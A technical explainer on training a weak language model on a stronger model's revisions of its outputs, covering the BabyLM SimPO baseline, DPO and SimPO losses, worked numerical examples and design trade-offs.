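# Training a weaker language model on a stronger model's revisions of its outputs

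## What does it mean to train a model on a stronger model's revisions?

Training on revisions uses a stronger language model, the *teacher*, to improve a weaker one, the *student*. The student writes a *completion*, a text that continues a given context or answers a prompt, and the teacher writes a corrected version, called a *revision*. Developers then adjust the student to make it more likely to produce the revision, either in absolute terms or relative to its original completion.

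The method is one form of *AI feedback*, in which a model provides judgements, critiques or rewritten text that human annotators used to provide. One attraction is the lower price. In *Lecture 7* of a course on training language models, Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs from one dollar to more than ten, while a model's label costs less than a cent.

The fullest published example comes from the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on no more text than a person might encounter while growing up. *BabyLM Turns 3* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) announced a baseline in which Llama-3.1 Instruct 8B, Meta's eight-billion-parameter model, revises the completions of GPT-2 Small, a far smaller model from 2019.

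### Next-token prediction and fine-tuning

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats. After "the dogs", a weak model might give "was" a probability of 0.3 and "were" a probability of 0.2.

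The *language-modelling loss* measures how badly a model predicts a target text. For a target $y$ of $T$ tokens that follows a context $x$, it is the average negative log-probability of each token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $y_{<t}$ is the target tokens before position $t$. If the target is "were barking" and the model gives its two tokens probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, the loss is (1.61 + 0.69) / 2, or 1.15. A model that predicted both tokens with certainty would have a loss of zero. Training makes many small changes to $\theta$, each lowering the loss on some batch of text.

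Developers first train the model with this loss on a large general corpus. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is a later round of training with the same loss on targets they chose, such as "Bonjour" for the prompt "Translate 'good morning' into French". Training with this loss makes the target more likely. The loss doesn't include what the model would have written by itself, so it has no term for any particular mistake.

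### Preference pairs and DPO

A *preference pair* consists of two completions of the same context, one marked as better, so it includes the mistake as well as the correction. For the context "When she opened the gate," the preferred completion might be "the dogs were barking" and the rejected one "the dogs was barking". *Preference optimisation* is training that raises the probability of preferred completions relative to rejected ones.

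The standard loss for this purpose comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, or DPO. They start from the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which every completion has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Earlier methods trained a separate model to estimate the reward, then used reinforcement learning to maximise it, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting away from a frozen reference copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ of the starting model. That penalised problem has a known best solution, in which $\pi(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives

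$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The normalising constant $Z(x)$ is too expensive to compute, but it depends on the context alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two completions of the same context. What remains is a loss on the language model itself. Let $\Delta(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the change in a completion's log-probability since the reference copy was frozen. The loss is then

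$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l))\big)\Big]$$

The expectation is an average over the preference pairs in the data. At the start of training, the model equals its reference copy, so both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. If the log-probability of the preferred completion then rises by 2 and that of the rejected one falls by 3, the loss drops to 0.47 with $\beta$ at 0.1. The loss would be the same if the log-probability of the preferred completion fell by 1 and that of the rejected one fell by 6, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. DPO can therefore make the preferred completion less probable while widening the gap between it and the rejected one, an effect that researchers call *likelihood displacement*.

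The more wrongly the model currently orders the pair, the larger the update. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting. SimPO, the loss used in the BabyLM baseline, still compares pairs but drops the reference copy.

### Whose text the student learns from

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is whatever chooses the actions, which for a language model are tokens. Text that the student itself has sampled is therefore *on-policy*, and text from any other source is *off-policy*. In *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) use *on-policy* strictly, so even the output of an earlier copy of the student counts as off-policy once further training has changed the student.

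The difference matters because a model generates each token based on the ones it has already written. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares off-policy learning to watching a chess grandmaster, whose excellent moves occur in positions a novice rarely reaches. A student that makes an early mistake no teacher would make has to continue from text unlike anything in its training data, which makes further mistakes more likely. In the theory of imitation learning, an error rate of $\epsilon$ per step on the expert's own path can grow into a total error of order $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps. Expert guidance in the states the learner actually reaches improves on that bound, provided the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. Lambert regards the bound as more of an analogy for language models, because it counts wrong actions while their losses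 compare probabilities.

A revision is off-policy because the teacher wrote it, but it is based on the student's on-policy completion and may repeat most of it.

### What a stronger model can supply

Suppose a student continues "When she opened the gate," with "the dogs was barking at the postman." A teacher can help in several ways, which require developers to have different kinds of access to it.

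| Supervision | Example | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh answer | "a cat ran out into the road." | The teacher's text |
| Ranking | "A is better than B." | The teacher's text, as little as one letter |
| Critique | "The verb should agree with 'dogs'." | The teacher's text, and a model able to act on it |
| Token probabilities | After "the dogs": "were" 0.6, "had" 0.1, "was" 0.01 | The teacher's probabilities, over a vocabulary that both models share |
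| Revision | "the dogs were barking at the postman." | The teacher's text |

Fresh answers are the easiest to use, because developers can fine-tune the student on them directly. Each one is a complete example of good text, but it may not show what the student got wrong. For example, if the student used "was" incorrectly, a fresh sentence about a cat contains no evidence of that mistake.

A ranking does give the student feedback on its own writing, but only a little. A choice between two completions carries at most one bit of information, however long they are, and that bit does not show where the fault is. Two completions also tend to differ in many ways, most of them irrelevant. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a credit assignment problem, because the training process has to identify which differences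 led to the preference. The same problem arises when a teacher's fresh answer is paired with the student's answer. *SODA* (2026) uses such pairs because they require only text from the teacher.

If the teacher only writes a critique, some model still has to make the correction. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) tested how well models do this on a deliberately simple task. Each model received a sentence with up to ten offensive words and an instruction to remove up to three specific ones. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time. A version with about 6.7 billion parameters did so 8.7% of the time, and the smaller ones about 1%. Small models have improved since, but a student the size of GPT-2 is poorly suited to acting on written feedback. It doesn't need that ability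 if the teacher makes the correction itself.

Token probabilities are the richest signal. At each position $c$ in a text, the student can learn to match the teacher's whole distribution $q$ over the vocabulary $V$, with the loss

$$-\sum_{a \in V} q(a \mid c)\log\pi_\theta(a \mid c)$$

From the numbers in the table, the student can learn that "were" is the best choice, that "had" would also do and that "was" is nearly ruled out, whereas a single target text gives it only one word. Obtaining those numbers requires access to the inside of the teacher. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) calls such access impractical for proprietary models, which outsiders usually reach only through an interface that returns text. In BabyLM, Charpentier and colleagues forbid participants to reveal the teacher's weights, hidden states or output distribution to the student. The two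 models in their baseline have different vocabularies in any case.

That leaves the revision, which needs only text and still responds to what the student wrote. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues write the procedure in two lines, for a student $M$ and a prompt $x$:

$$y_l = M(x), \qquad y_w = \text{Reviser}(x, y_l)$$

Comparing the original text with the revision shows which passages the teacher changed, and how. The unchanged passages are also informative, because they suggest what was already acceptable. The comparison doesn't show why the teacher made each change or how much each one matters. In one of their examples, the prompt contains a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris. The answer from the student, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gives the number in Paris as two in one line and three in the next. The teacher, GPT-4 Turbo, corrects the two to a three, but it also adds a remark on Paris's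 "iconic status as a culinary capital", which the prompt didn't ask for and the table doesn't support. A student trained on this revision gets both the correction and the remark, with nothing to mark the remark as optional.

### Where the idea came from

In early work, humans wrote the critiques. In a 2022 experiment, Scheurer and colleagues commented on 100 summaries of Reddit posts written by InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. InstructGPT then used each comment to write 20 refinements of the summary, and an automatic similarity measure picked the one closest to the comment. When GPT-3 was fine-tuned on the selected refinements, human evaluators preferred its summaries to the Reddit users' own 51% of the time, compared with 44% when it was fine-tuned on the unrefined summaries. This gap is only suggestive, because the test used 100 posts and each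 figure has a standard error of five points.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) is the fuller version of this work. It used 5,000 posts and hired annotators, and named the method Imitation learning from Language Feedback. It selected refinements differently, by asking a language model whether each one incorporated the feedback and training on the one with the highest probability of "yes". Human evaluators preferred these choices to random ones 56% of the time, so selection helped only a little. In both studies, a person identified what was wrong and the model did the rewriting.

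*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) removed the person from that process. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic took an assistant trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, and gave it requests meant to elicit harmful answers. The assistant then criticised its own answer against a principle drawn at random from a list of 16 and rewrote the answer, without help from a stronger model. It did this four times for each of 182,831 prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful. Scores for harmlessness rose with every round of revision, while scores for pure helpfulness fell. Writing critiques first improved the revisions of small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones, and many critiques were inaccurate or overstated even when the revision was an improvement.

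*CITING* (Feng, Wang and Sun, 2023) uses a stronger model, GPT-3.5, to revise LLaMA-7B's answers to 1,000 instructions, using a rubric for each type of instruction. Unlike in plain imitation, the student's input includes its own first answer as well as the instruction and the rubric, and the target is the revision, so the student learns to revise. In use, it drafts an answer and then corrects the draft. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the results to those of an ordinarily fine-tuned LLaMA-7B in 65 to 88% of comparisons, depending on the dataset and the criterion. Since the CITING model had both a better teacher and a second attempt at each answer, we can't tell from these figures how much the revisions contributed.

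Meta brought edited answers into large-scale preference training. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators compared two responses to a prompt and, for part of the data, improved the better one, either by hand or by prompting the model with feedback. The edited response was then ranked above the chosen one, and the chosen one above the rejected one. Later in 2024, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had a stronger model do the editing. They judged that Meta's edits aimed for a large gap in quality, whereas they wanted the smallest change that would improve an answer.

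Methods from late 2026 aim for even smaller changes. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026), an editor replaces only the span where the student goes wrong, for instance where it switches to another language after being told to reason in Chinese. The student continues from the corrected text, and the imitation loss covers only the replaced spans. *Edit, Don't Imitate* (2026) uses no written revision. The training program prompts the teacher for the smallest possible correction to a wrong solution, but instead of having the teacher write one, it reads the probabilities that the teacher, under that prompt, gives to the tokens the student has already written. This method again requires access to the teacher's probabilities.

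### The two uses of a revision

A revision can be used in training in two ways. It can be a target to imitate, replacing $y$ in the language-modelling loss, which then doesn't include the student's original completion. It can also be the preferred completion $y_w$ in a pair with the original completion $y_l$, and training then lowers the probability of $y_l$ relative to $y_w$. The BabyLM baseline uses every revision both ways, first for imitation and then in a pair under SimPO.

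## How does the procedure run, step by step?

The BabyLM baseline alternates between generating text and training on it. It runs for 20 rounds, each on a new twentieth of the corpus, as Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues describe in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025). A round has five steps:

1. The training program cuts the round's text into passages of 512 tokens and gives the student the first 256 tokens of each passage as context.
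2. The student samples a completion.
3. The teacher receives the context and the completion, and writes a revision.
4. The student trains for seven epochs, or passes over the data, on the contexts and revisions with the language-modelling loss.
5. The student trains for two more epochs with SimPO, on pairs made of the revision and the original completion.

The next round starts from the updated student, so its completions should contain fewer of the old mistakes and perhaps some new ones.

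### What the student reads and writes

The student has the architecture of GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters according to Gül's *Model Card for the Preference Optimization Interaction Baseline*. It starts from random weights rather than OpenAI's 2019 weights, which were trained on far more text than the challenge allows. It therefore has to learn English from the same procedure that corrects it, whereas most work on revisions fine-tunes a model that can already write.

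The corpus combines six sources. The organisers split each source into 20 equal chunks, and each round uses one chunk from each source, drawn at random without replacement. Every round therefore contains about 5 million words, with the sources in the same proportions. Roughly 1.45 million words come from transcripts of speech to children, 1.3 million from children's stories and 1 million from film subtitles. The rest come from Simple English Wikipedia and recorded conversations.

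The student writes each completion using *nucleus sampling* with a threshold $p$ of 0.8. At each position, the program ranks the vocabulary by probability, keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches $p$, and samples only from those. Suppose that after "the dogs" the student assigns "was" a probability of 0.3, "were" 0.2, "had" 0.2 and "ran" 0.15, and spreads the remaining 0.15 over thousands of other tokens. The first four total 0.85, so the program discards the rest, and the chance of "was" rises to 0.3 / 0.85, or about 35%. This method removes rare slips but keeps the mistakes to which the student assigns a high probability, which most need correction.

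### The correction prompt

The teacher, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also samples with $p$ at 0.8. The organisers describe the completion in the prompt as the work of "a student of English" and ask for a corrected version that is grammatical, coherent and relevant to the context. They don't limit the number of changes or ask the teacher to keep the completion's wording or length.

The prompt also includes a fallback for incomprehensible student text, which is for the teacher to "output your own independent completion". But the final instruction for every passage, readable or not, is "Now produce your own completion of the Partial Text." Taken literally, this is a request for a fresh answer, which blurs the line between correcting the student's text and replacing it.

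The organisers also write the opening of the teacher's reply, which has the opposite effect. This opening repeats the context and ends with the label "Corrected Completion:", and the teacher continues from there. Starting at this point also makes the teacher less likely to begin with a remark such as "Here is the corrected text".

### One passage from start to finish

The following example is invented, and its context is much shorter than 256 tokens.

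- **Context:** "Anna walked up the path with a letter in her hand. When she opened the gate,"
- **Student's completion:** "the dogs was barking at the postman. He were very Tuesday and went to the dogs."
- **Teacher's revision:** "the dogs were barking at the postman. He was very frightened and ran to the road."

The teacher has corrected two verbs and replaced "Tuesday" with an adjective. It has also changed where the postman goes, although the student's version was grammatical. The passage now yields two training records:

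| Record | Training stage | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Text to imitate | Seven epochs with the language-modelling loss | "Anna walked up the path with a letter in her hand. When she opened the gate, the dogs were barking at the postman. He was very frightened and ran to the road." |
| Preference pair | Two epochs with SimPO | The context, with the revision as the preferred completion and "the dogs was barking at the postman. He were very Tuesday and went to the dogs." as the rejected one |

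The training text runs from the start of the context to the end of the revision. Charpentier and colleagues apply the language-modelling loss to this "full teacher-corrected datapoint", which suggests that the student learns to predict the context (Anna's walk up the path) as well as the revision (the barking dogs). If so, humans wrote about half of the text it imitates and Llama wrote the other half.

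In the preference pair, the context serves only as a condition. For a context $x$, a revision $y_w$ and a completion $y_l$, the loss at this stage is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}(x, y_w, y_l) + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(y_w \mid x)$$

The SimPO term compares the average log-probability per token of the two texts. Here, $\beta = 2$ scales the comparison, and $\gamma = 1$ sets the margin by which the revision should lead. The second term, which the organisers took from Meta's recipe for Llama 3, trains the student to predict the revision itself. Both stages use AdamW, a standard algorithm for updating a model's weights, with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$.

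Seven epochs of imitation have changed the student before SimPO begins. It may no longer write "the dogs was", but the pair still has that phrase as the rejected text. These completions are already off-policy under Song and Zheng's strict definition.

### The word budget

Much of this design follows from the rules of the challenge. In the 2025 interaction track, a student could train on at most 100 million words of outside text, including the teacher's writing but not counting repetitions. The student could generate at most another 100 million words. In total, it could see at most one billion words, counting repeated passes and its own output.

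The baseline comes close to these limits, assuming that completions and revisions are about as long as the text they replace. The contexts contain about 50 million words and the revisions another 50 million, so together they use up the allowance for outside text. The student writes about 50 million words, half of its limit. Nine epochs over the contexts and revisions expose the student to about 900 million words, leaving about 100 million for its own completions.

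Entrants had to pick their teacher from a short list, on which the baseline's Llama was the largest model. They could fine-tune it without restriction. Charpentier and colleagues didn't count the teacher's original training text towards the budget, but they did count the training text of any other helper model, even a program that labels parts of speech. In return, entrants couldn't reveal the teacher's weights or probabilities to the student, so the student could learn from the teacher only through text or scores.

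For the 2026 challenge, the organisers dropped the separate track and allowed teachers in the two main English tracks, which have limits of 10 million and 100 million words (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). They also added the teacher's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, to the list of things the student can't access. They chose the SimPO model as a baseline for both tracks.

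### When a revision is really a fresh answer

In the first round the student's weights are random, so its completions should be close to random strings of tokens. A teacher that follows the prompt will treat them as incomprehensible and write its own text. Many early "revisions" are therefore probably new answers. This is an inference from the recipe, since Charpentier and colleagues don't report how often the teacher wrote its own text.

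An experiment with the same student architecture and teacher gives some idea of how long this phase might last. *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) had the teacher score the student's stories instead of revising them, and trained the student to earn higher scores. After 20 million words of ordinary training, the student's stories scored almost zero, and the feedback barely improved them. The student needed between 20 and 50 million words of this training before the feedback was useful.

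The number of rounds it takes to reach that threshold depends on whether repeated passes count. If they do, the baseline student trains on about 45 million words in its first round. Without them, it reaches 20 million words after four rounds and 50 million after ten. The fresh answers could therefore become rare after one round or remain common for half of the training. This comparison is rough because a story can score badly and still be comprehensible enough to correct.

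More training doesn't remove the problem entirely. Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, asked BabyLlama, an entry from an earlier challenge, what it likes to do in summer. Its reply included the sentence "The months are hotter and colder." The sentence is grammatical, but a teacher would have to guess its intended meaning. The correction prompt doesn't define "incomprehensible", so the teacher might correct one sentence like this and replace the next.

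The human-written second half of each passage also seems to go unused. The student trains on the first half and the revision, while the teacher's prompt contains only the first half and the student's completion. The word budget supports this reading, because including the original endings would bring the outside text to about 150 million words. If so, the student gets only half the human writing that an ordinary model would get from the same corpus, and Llama's writing replaces the rest.

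However, Mayer Martins and colleagues say that the baseline student first trains for seven epochs on the BabyLM corpus, then for two epochs that combine next-word prediction with reinforcement learning. That student would see the human endings seven times and write passably before the teacher revised anything, so both inferences would be wrong. Charpentier and colleagues' account has more weight because they built the baseline. The training code would show which account is correct. So would the generated texts, because one could count how many of the student's words remain in each revision, round by round.

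### Choices for anyone adapting the recipe

Anyone reusing this procedure has to decide how much the teacher may change. The BabyLM prompt sets no limit, which suits a student whose drafts are often beyond repair. However, some of the resulting changes don't correct a mistake, such as the postman's new destination. Minimal edits of the kind D'Oosterlinck and colleagues favoured would avoid this, but a draft as poor as "He were very Tuesday" has little worth preserving.

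Salhan and colleagues moved further from minimal editing in ContingentChat, a related method for dialogue. Their student first trained on 100 million words, and then the same Llama model improved its replies. They told the teacher to avoid copying and to keep each reply concise and coherent. A user could also change the instruction during training, allowing free rewriting at first and asking for smaller edits once the drafts become readable.

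Another decision is how often to sample new completions from the student. In the baseline, each passage gets one completion and one revision, and the student trains on that revision for all nine epochs within a single round. With fewer, larger rounds, more completions would come from an outdated version of the student. More, smaller rounds would keep the completions closer to what the current student writes, but the student would go over a smaller set of texts nine times before moving on, which increases the risk of memorising them. ContingentChat uses five rounds, each on a separate part of its data.

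One could instead sample new completions for old passages, but each would need a new revision, and in BabyLM a single revision per passage already uses up the allowance. Outside the challenge, the main obstacle is the computing time needed to generate text. Mayer Martins and colleagues used 20 GPU hours for reinforcement learning with 1 million words of input, because the student had to write 20 million words of stories. Ordinary training on 900 million words took less than 10 GPU hours.

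The remaining choice is whether to filter the revisions. Charpentier and colleagues describe no filter, so the student is trained to imitate even a bad revision for seven epochs and then to prefer it for two. The teacher might add a comment despite the instructions, repeat itself, or return the draft unchanged. If the draft is unchanged, the two texts in the preference pair are identical and the SimPO term provides no training signal.

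A teacher trained to avoid toxic text might also refuse to revise it, and without a filter the student would learn to imitate the refusal. Choshen and colleagues report that models trained on the BabyLM corpus can produce toxic text and hate speech, which made longer exchanges with a teacher difficult. They released a detoxified corpus for 2026.

Salhan and colleagues use automatic checks for repetition to discard low-quality replies from the teacher. These checks take little compute but catch only surface faults, so a fluent revision that reverses the student's meaning would pass.

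## What does the SimPO loss do with a revision?

SimPO compares the probability the student gives to the revision with the probability it gives to its own completion, and trains the student until the revision leads by a set margin. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed it as a simpler alternative to DPO. It scores each text by its average log-probability per token:

$$a(y) = \frac{\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

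Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the student, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the whole text $y$ after the context $x$, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in $y$. The score is the language-modelling loss with its sign reversed, so a value closer to zero means a more probable text. Scores are in *nats*, the unit of natural logarithms. A token with a probability of 0.22 has a log-probability of about −1.5 nats, and one with 0.05 has about −3.0.

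The *lead* of a revision $y_w$ over a completion $y_l$ is $a(y_w) - a(y_l)$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[a(y_w) - a(y_l)] - \gamma\big)$$

The constant $\beta$ scales the lead, $\gamma$ is the margin subtracted from it, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in DPO.

Without the division by length, every extra token would lower a text's score, so a long revision would score lower than a short completion just because it is longer. Training would then compensate by inflating the probability of long texts. Meng and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. After a correction for length, Mistral-7B trained with SimPO won 21.5% of comparisons. Without the division, the model produced long, repetitive text and its win rate fell to 11.9%. Removing only the margin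 lowered the win rate to 16.8%. Training with DPO instead gave 15.1%.

The margin mattered less for Mistral-Instruct, which had written both answers in each of its training pairs. Removing the margin lowered that model's score by only 1.2 points.

### The gradient

Let $u = \beta(a(y_w) - a(y_l)) - \gamma$, so that the loss is $-\log\sigma(u)$. Its derivative with respect to $u$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, and the chain rule gives

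$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\beta s\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right)$$

$$s = \sigma\big(\gamma - \beta(a(y_w) - a(y_l))\big)$$

Training moves the parameters against this gradient, which raises the probability of the revision and lowers that of the completion. The weight $s$ lies between 0 and 1 and is largest when the student scores the completion above the revision. Each token of the revision gets an upward push of $\beta s/|y_w|$ and each token of the completion gets a downward push of $\beta s/|y_l|$, so the total push on either text is $\beta s$, whatever its length. DPO gives every token the same push, so longer texts have more influence on training.

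The BabyLM baseline uses $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$. With those settings, some invented averages give the following results:

| Revision, nats per token | Completion, nats per token | Lead | Loss | Weight $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 4.02 | 0.98 |
| −1.7 | −1.7 | 0 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −1.6 | −1.7 | 0.1 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| −1.5 | −2.0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1.5 | −3.0 | 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

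The first row is what one would expect before any imitation, because the student sampled the completion from its own distribution and so usually gives it a higher probability than the teacher's revision. Seven epochs of imitation might bring the pair to the third row, where the revision has a slightly higher probability but the weight is still 0.69.

The revision meets the margin only when its average log-probability per token exceeds the completion's by $\gamma/\beta$, or 0.5 nats. The geometric mean of its token probabilities is then about 1.65 times the completion's. Over 256 tokens, the difference adds up to 128 nats. The gradient weight at the margin is still 0.5, so training keeps widening the gap, though more weakly than before. Since the loss depends only on this difference, SimPO allows likelihood displacement just as DPO does.

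### Training without a reference copy

Meng and colleagues rewrite DPO's comparison with its reference copy as a margin that differs from pair to pair:

$$\gamma_{\text{ref}} = \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

DPO therefore rewards improvement on the reference copy's ordering, even if that ordering was badly wrong. Suppose the revision and the completion have 100 tokens each and start at −3.0 and −1.5 nats per token, so the revision trails by 150 nats. If training narrows the gap by 30 nats, DPO's loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05 with $\beta$ at 0.1, and the pair has almost no further influence. The revision still trails by 120 nats, and SimPO would give the pair a weight of 0.97.

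This difference matters for a student trained from scratch. In the first BabyLM round, a reference copy would have trained on only one twentieth of the corpus, so there is little reason to preserve its preferences. Meng and colleagues suggest that staying close to a weak reference may not help. They also found that in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's own measure ranked correctly, the preferred answer still had a lower average log-probability than the rejected one.

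Dropping the reference model also changes the start of training. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) expresses each loss through a ratio that starts at 1 for DPO and close to $e^\gamma$ for SimPO. Every DPO pair therefore starts with a weight of 0.5. The SimPO value holds when the two texts are about equally probable. If the student would be very unlikely to write the revision, the ratio is much larger and the weight is close to 1. A pair in which the teacher replaced an unreadable completion with a fresh answer will therefore usually have more weight than one with a light correction.

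Meng and colleagues found that SimPO took about 20% less time to run and used about 10% less memory than a standard DPO implementation, though they note that computing the reference probabilities separately would remove the memory difference. The saving matters little for BabyLM, because the student is tiny compared with the teacher that writes the revisions.

Nothing in the SimPO loss keeps the student near its starting point. Meng and colleagues warn that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates. They saw no such collapse with well-tuned settings, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of large pretrained models. The BabyLM student lacks that robustness and trains at a much higher learning rate. But it also has less to forget, and seven more epochs of imitation follow each SimPO stage except the last, which could repair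 some damage. The final model comes directly from the last SimPO stage, so it gets no such repair.

### What the margin requires of a light edit

Meng and colleagues tested SimPO on pairs of separately written answers, whereas a lightly edited revision shares most of its text with the original. The two consequences below, for pairs of an original and its revision, are derived from the formula rather than from experiments.

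The fewer tokens a revision changes, the more each changed token must contribute to reach a given margin. Suppose the teacher replaces 5 tokens of a 100-token completion, one for one, and the 95 shared tokens are equally probable in both texts. The shared tokens cancel, so the revision's lead in average log-probability is the total difference at the five changed positions divided by 100. A lead of 0.5 nats per token then requires a total of 50 nats, or an average of 10 at each changed position. If the teacher had replaced all 100 tokens, an average of 0.5 nats at each would have been enough.

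Ten nats is a ratio of about 22,000 to 1. Suppose that after "the dogs" the student gives "was" a probability of 0.3 and "were" 0.2. Even if "were" rose to nearly 1, it would gain only 1.6 nats, so "was" would have to fall below 0.00005 to reach that ratio. This does no harm when "was" is an error, but when the teacher has swapped one acceptable word for another, the same pressure would almost eliminate a good word from that context.

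The weight $s$ also becomes a poor guide to what the student has learned. Suppose the student initially favours each original token over its replacement by 20 to 1, and training reverses those odds. The student has learned all five corrections, but the lead has moved only from −0.15 to 0.15, and $s$ has dropped only from 0.79 to 0.67. With DPO and $\beta$ at 0.1, the weight would have dropped from 0.50 to 0.05.

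When the weight $s$ is nearly constant, SimPO is nearly the same as a simpler loss that minimises $a(y_l) - a(y_w)$. *Harnessing Negative Signals* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that SimPO reduces to this loss as $\beta$ approaches zero, because $s$ approaches the constant $\sigma(\gamma)$. Light edits also keep $s$ nearly constant because their leads are small. In the paper's experiments, the simpler loss matched a well-tuned DPO at a low learning rate. At a higher rate, it learned quickly and then collapsed, with the log-probabilities of both texts and the accuracy of the answers all falling sharply.

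The assumption about shared tokens is exact only up to the first edit. After that, the same word follows different text, so "barking", for example, may be more probable after "were" than after "was". If the corrections made each of the 95 shared tokens 0.1 nats more probable, those tokens would supply 9.5 of the 50 nats. The corrections could equally make the shared tokens less probable, which would increase the deficit.

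Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) also argue in *ξ-DPO* that overlapping texts need a smaller margin. They divide $\gamma$ among token positions and point out that shared tokens need little or no separation. They measured win rates for Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, with GPT-4 as the judge. On pairs with a small gap between the two responses, with $\beta$ at 2, the win rate was 3.2% at $\gamma = 6$, 46.9% at $\gamma = 3$ and 49.5% at $\gamma = 1$. On pairs with a large gap, with $\beta$ at 10, it stayed between 30% and 31.5%.

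Fan and colleagues conclude that $\gamma$ matters mainly for small-gap data. But the margin in nats per token is $\gamma/\beta$, which ranged from 3 to 0.5 in the small-gap runs and only from 0.6 to 0.1 in the others, so some of the difference may come from $\beta$. They also didn't test $\gamma$ below 1 on the small-gap pairs, though the derivation suggests trying lower values. If 5% of tokens change and a difference of 3 nats at each is enough, the corresponding $\gamma$ at $\beta = 2$ is 0.3, the lowest value in Meng and colleagues' search.

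### What length normalisation does to shared text

The second consequence appears when the revision and the completion differ in length. Suppose the teacher keeps the opening of a 100-token completion and rewrites the rest, producing a revision of 120 tokens. Each token in the shared opening follows identical text in both versions, so it has the same log-probability in both. In DPO these terms cancel exactly. In SimPO one is divided by 120 and the other by 100, which leaves a coefficient of

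$$2\left(\frac{1}{120} - \frac{1}{100}\right) \approx -0.0033$$

The negative sign means that training makes the shared opening less probable, although the teacher chose to keep it. The BabyLM baseline also adds 0.2 times the language-modelling loss on the revision, which pushes the other way. If that loss is an average over the revision's tokens, each one receives 0.2/120, or about 0.0017:

| Token | Push from SimPO, before multiplying by $s$ | Push from the language-modelling term |
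|---|---|---|
| In the shared opening | −0.0033 | +0.0017 |
| Only in the revision | +0.0167 | +0.0017 |
| Only in the completion | −0.0200 | 0 |

At full weight, the extra term offsets half of the downward push on the opening. Once the revision meets the margin, $s$ is 0.5 and the extra term cancels the push completely. The opening loses probability whenever the revision is longer than the completion by more than a fraction $0.1/s$, which is 10% at full weight and 20% at a weight of 0.5. If the revision is shorter, SimPO raises the opening's probability.

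The effect on any one token is small, especially where the student is already confident. Raising or lowering a token's log-probability changes its raw score in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so a shared token with a probability of 0.95 responds a twentieth as much as a very improbable one. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) also find in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* that improbable tokens dominate the gradient. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5 nats, but the largest drop in a response was typically about 10 nats.

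Small effects could still add up over many passages if the teacher usually writes more than the student, as models used for feedback often do. Charpentier and colleagues don't report the lengths of the revisions, so the direction of the effect in BabyLM is unknown.

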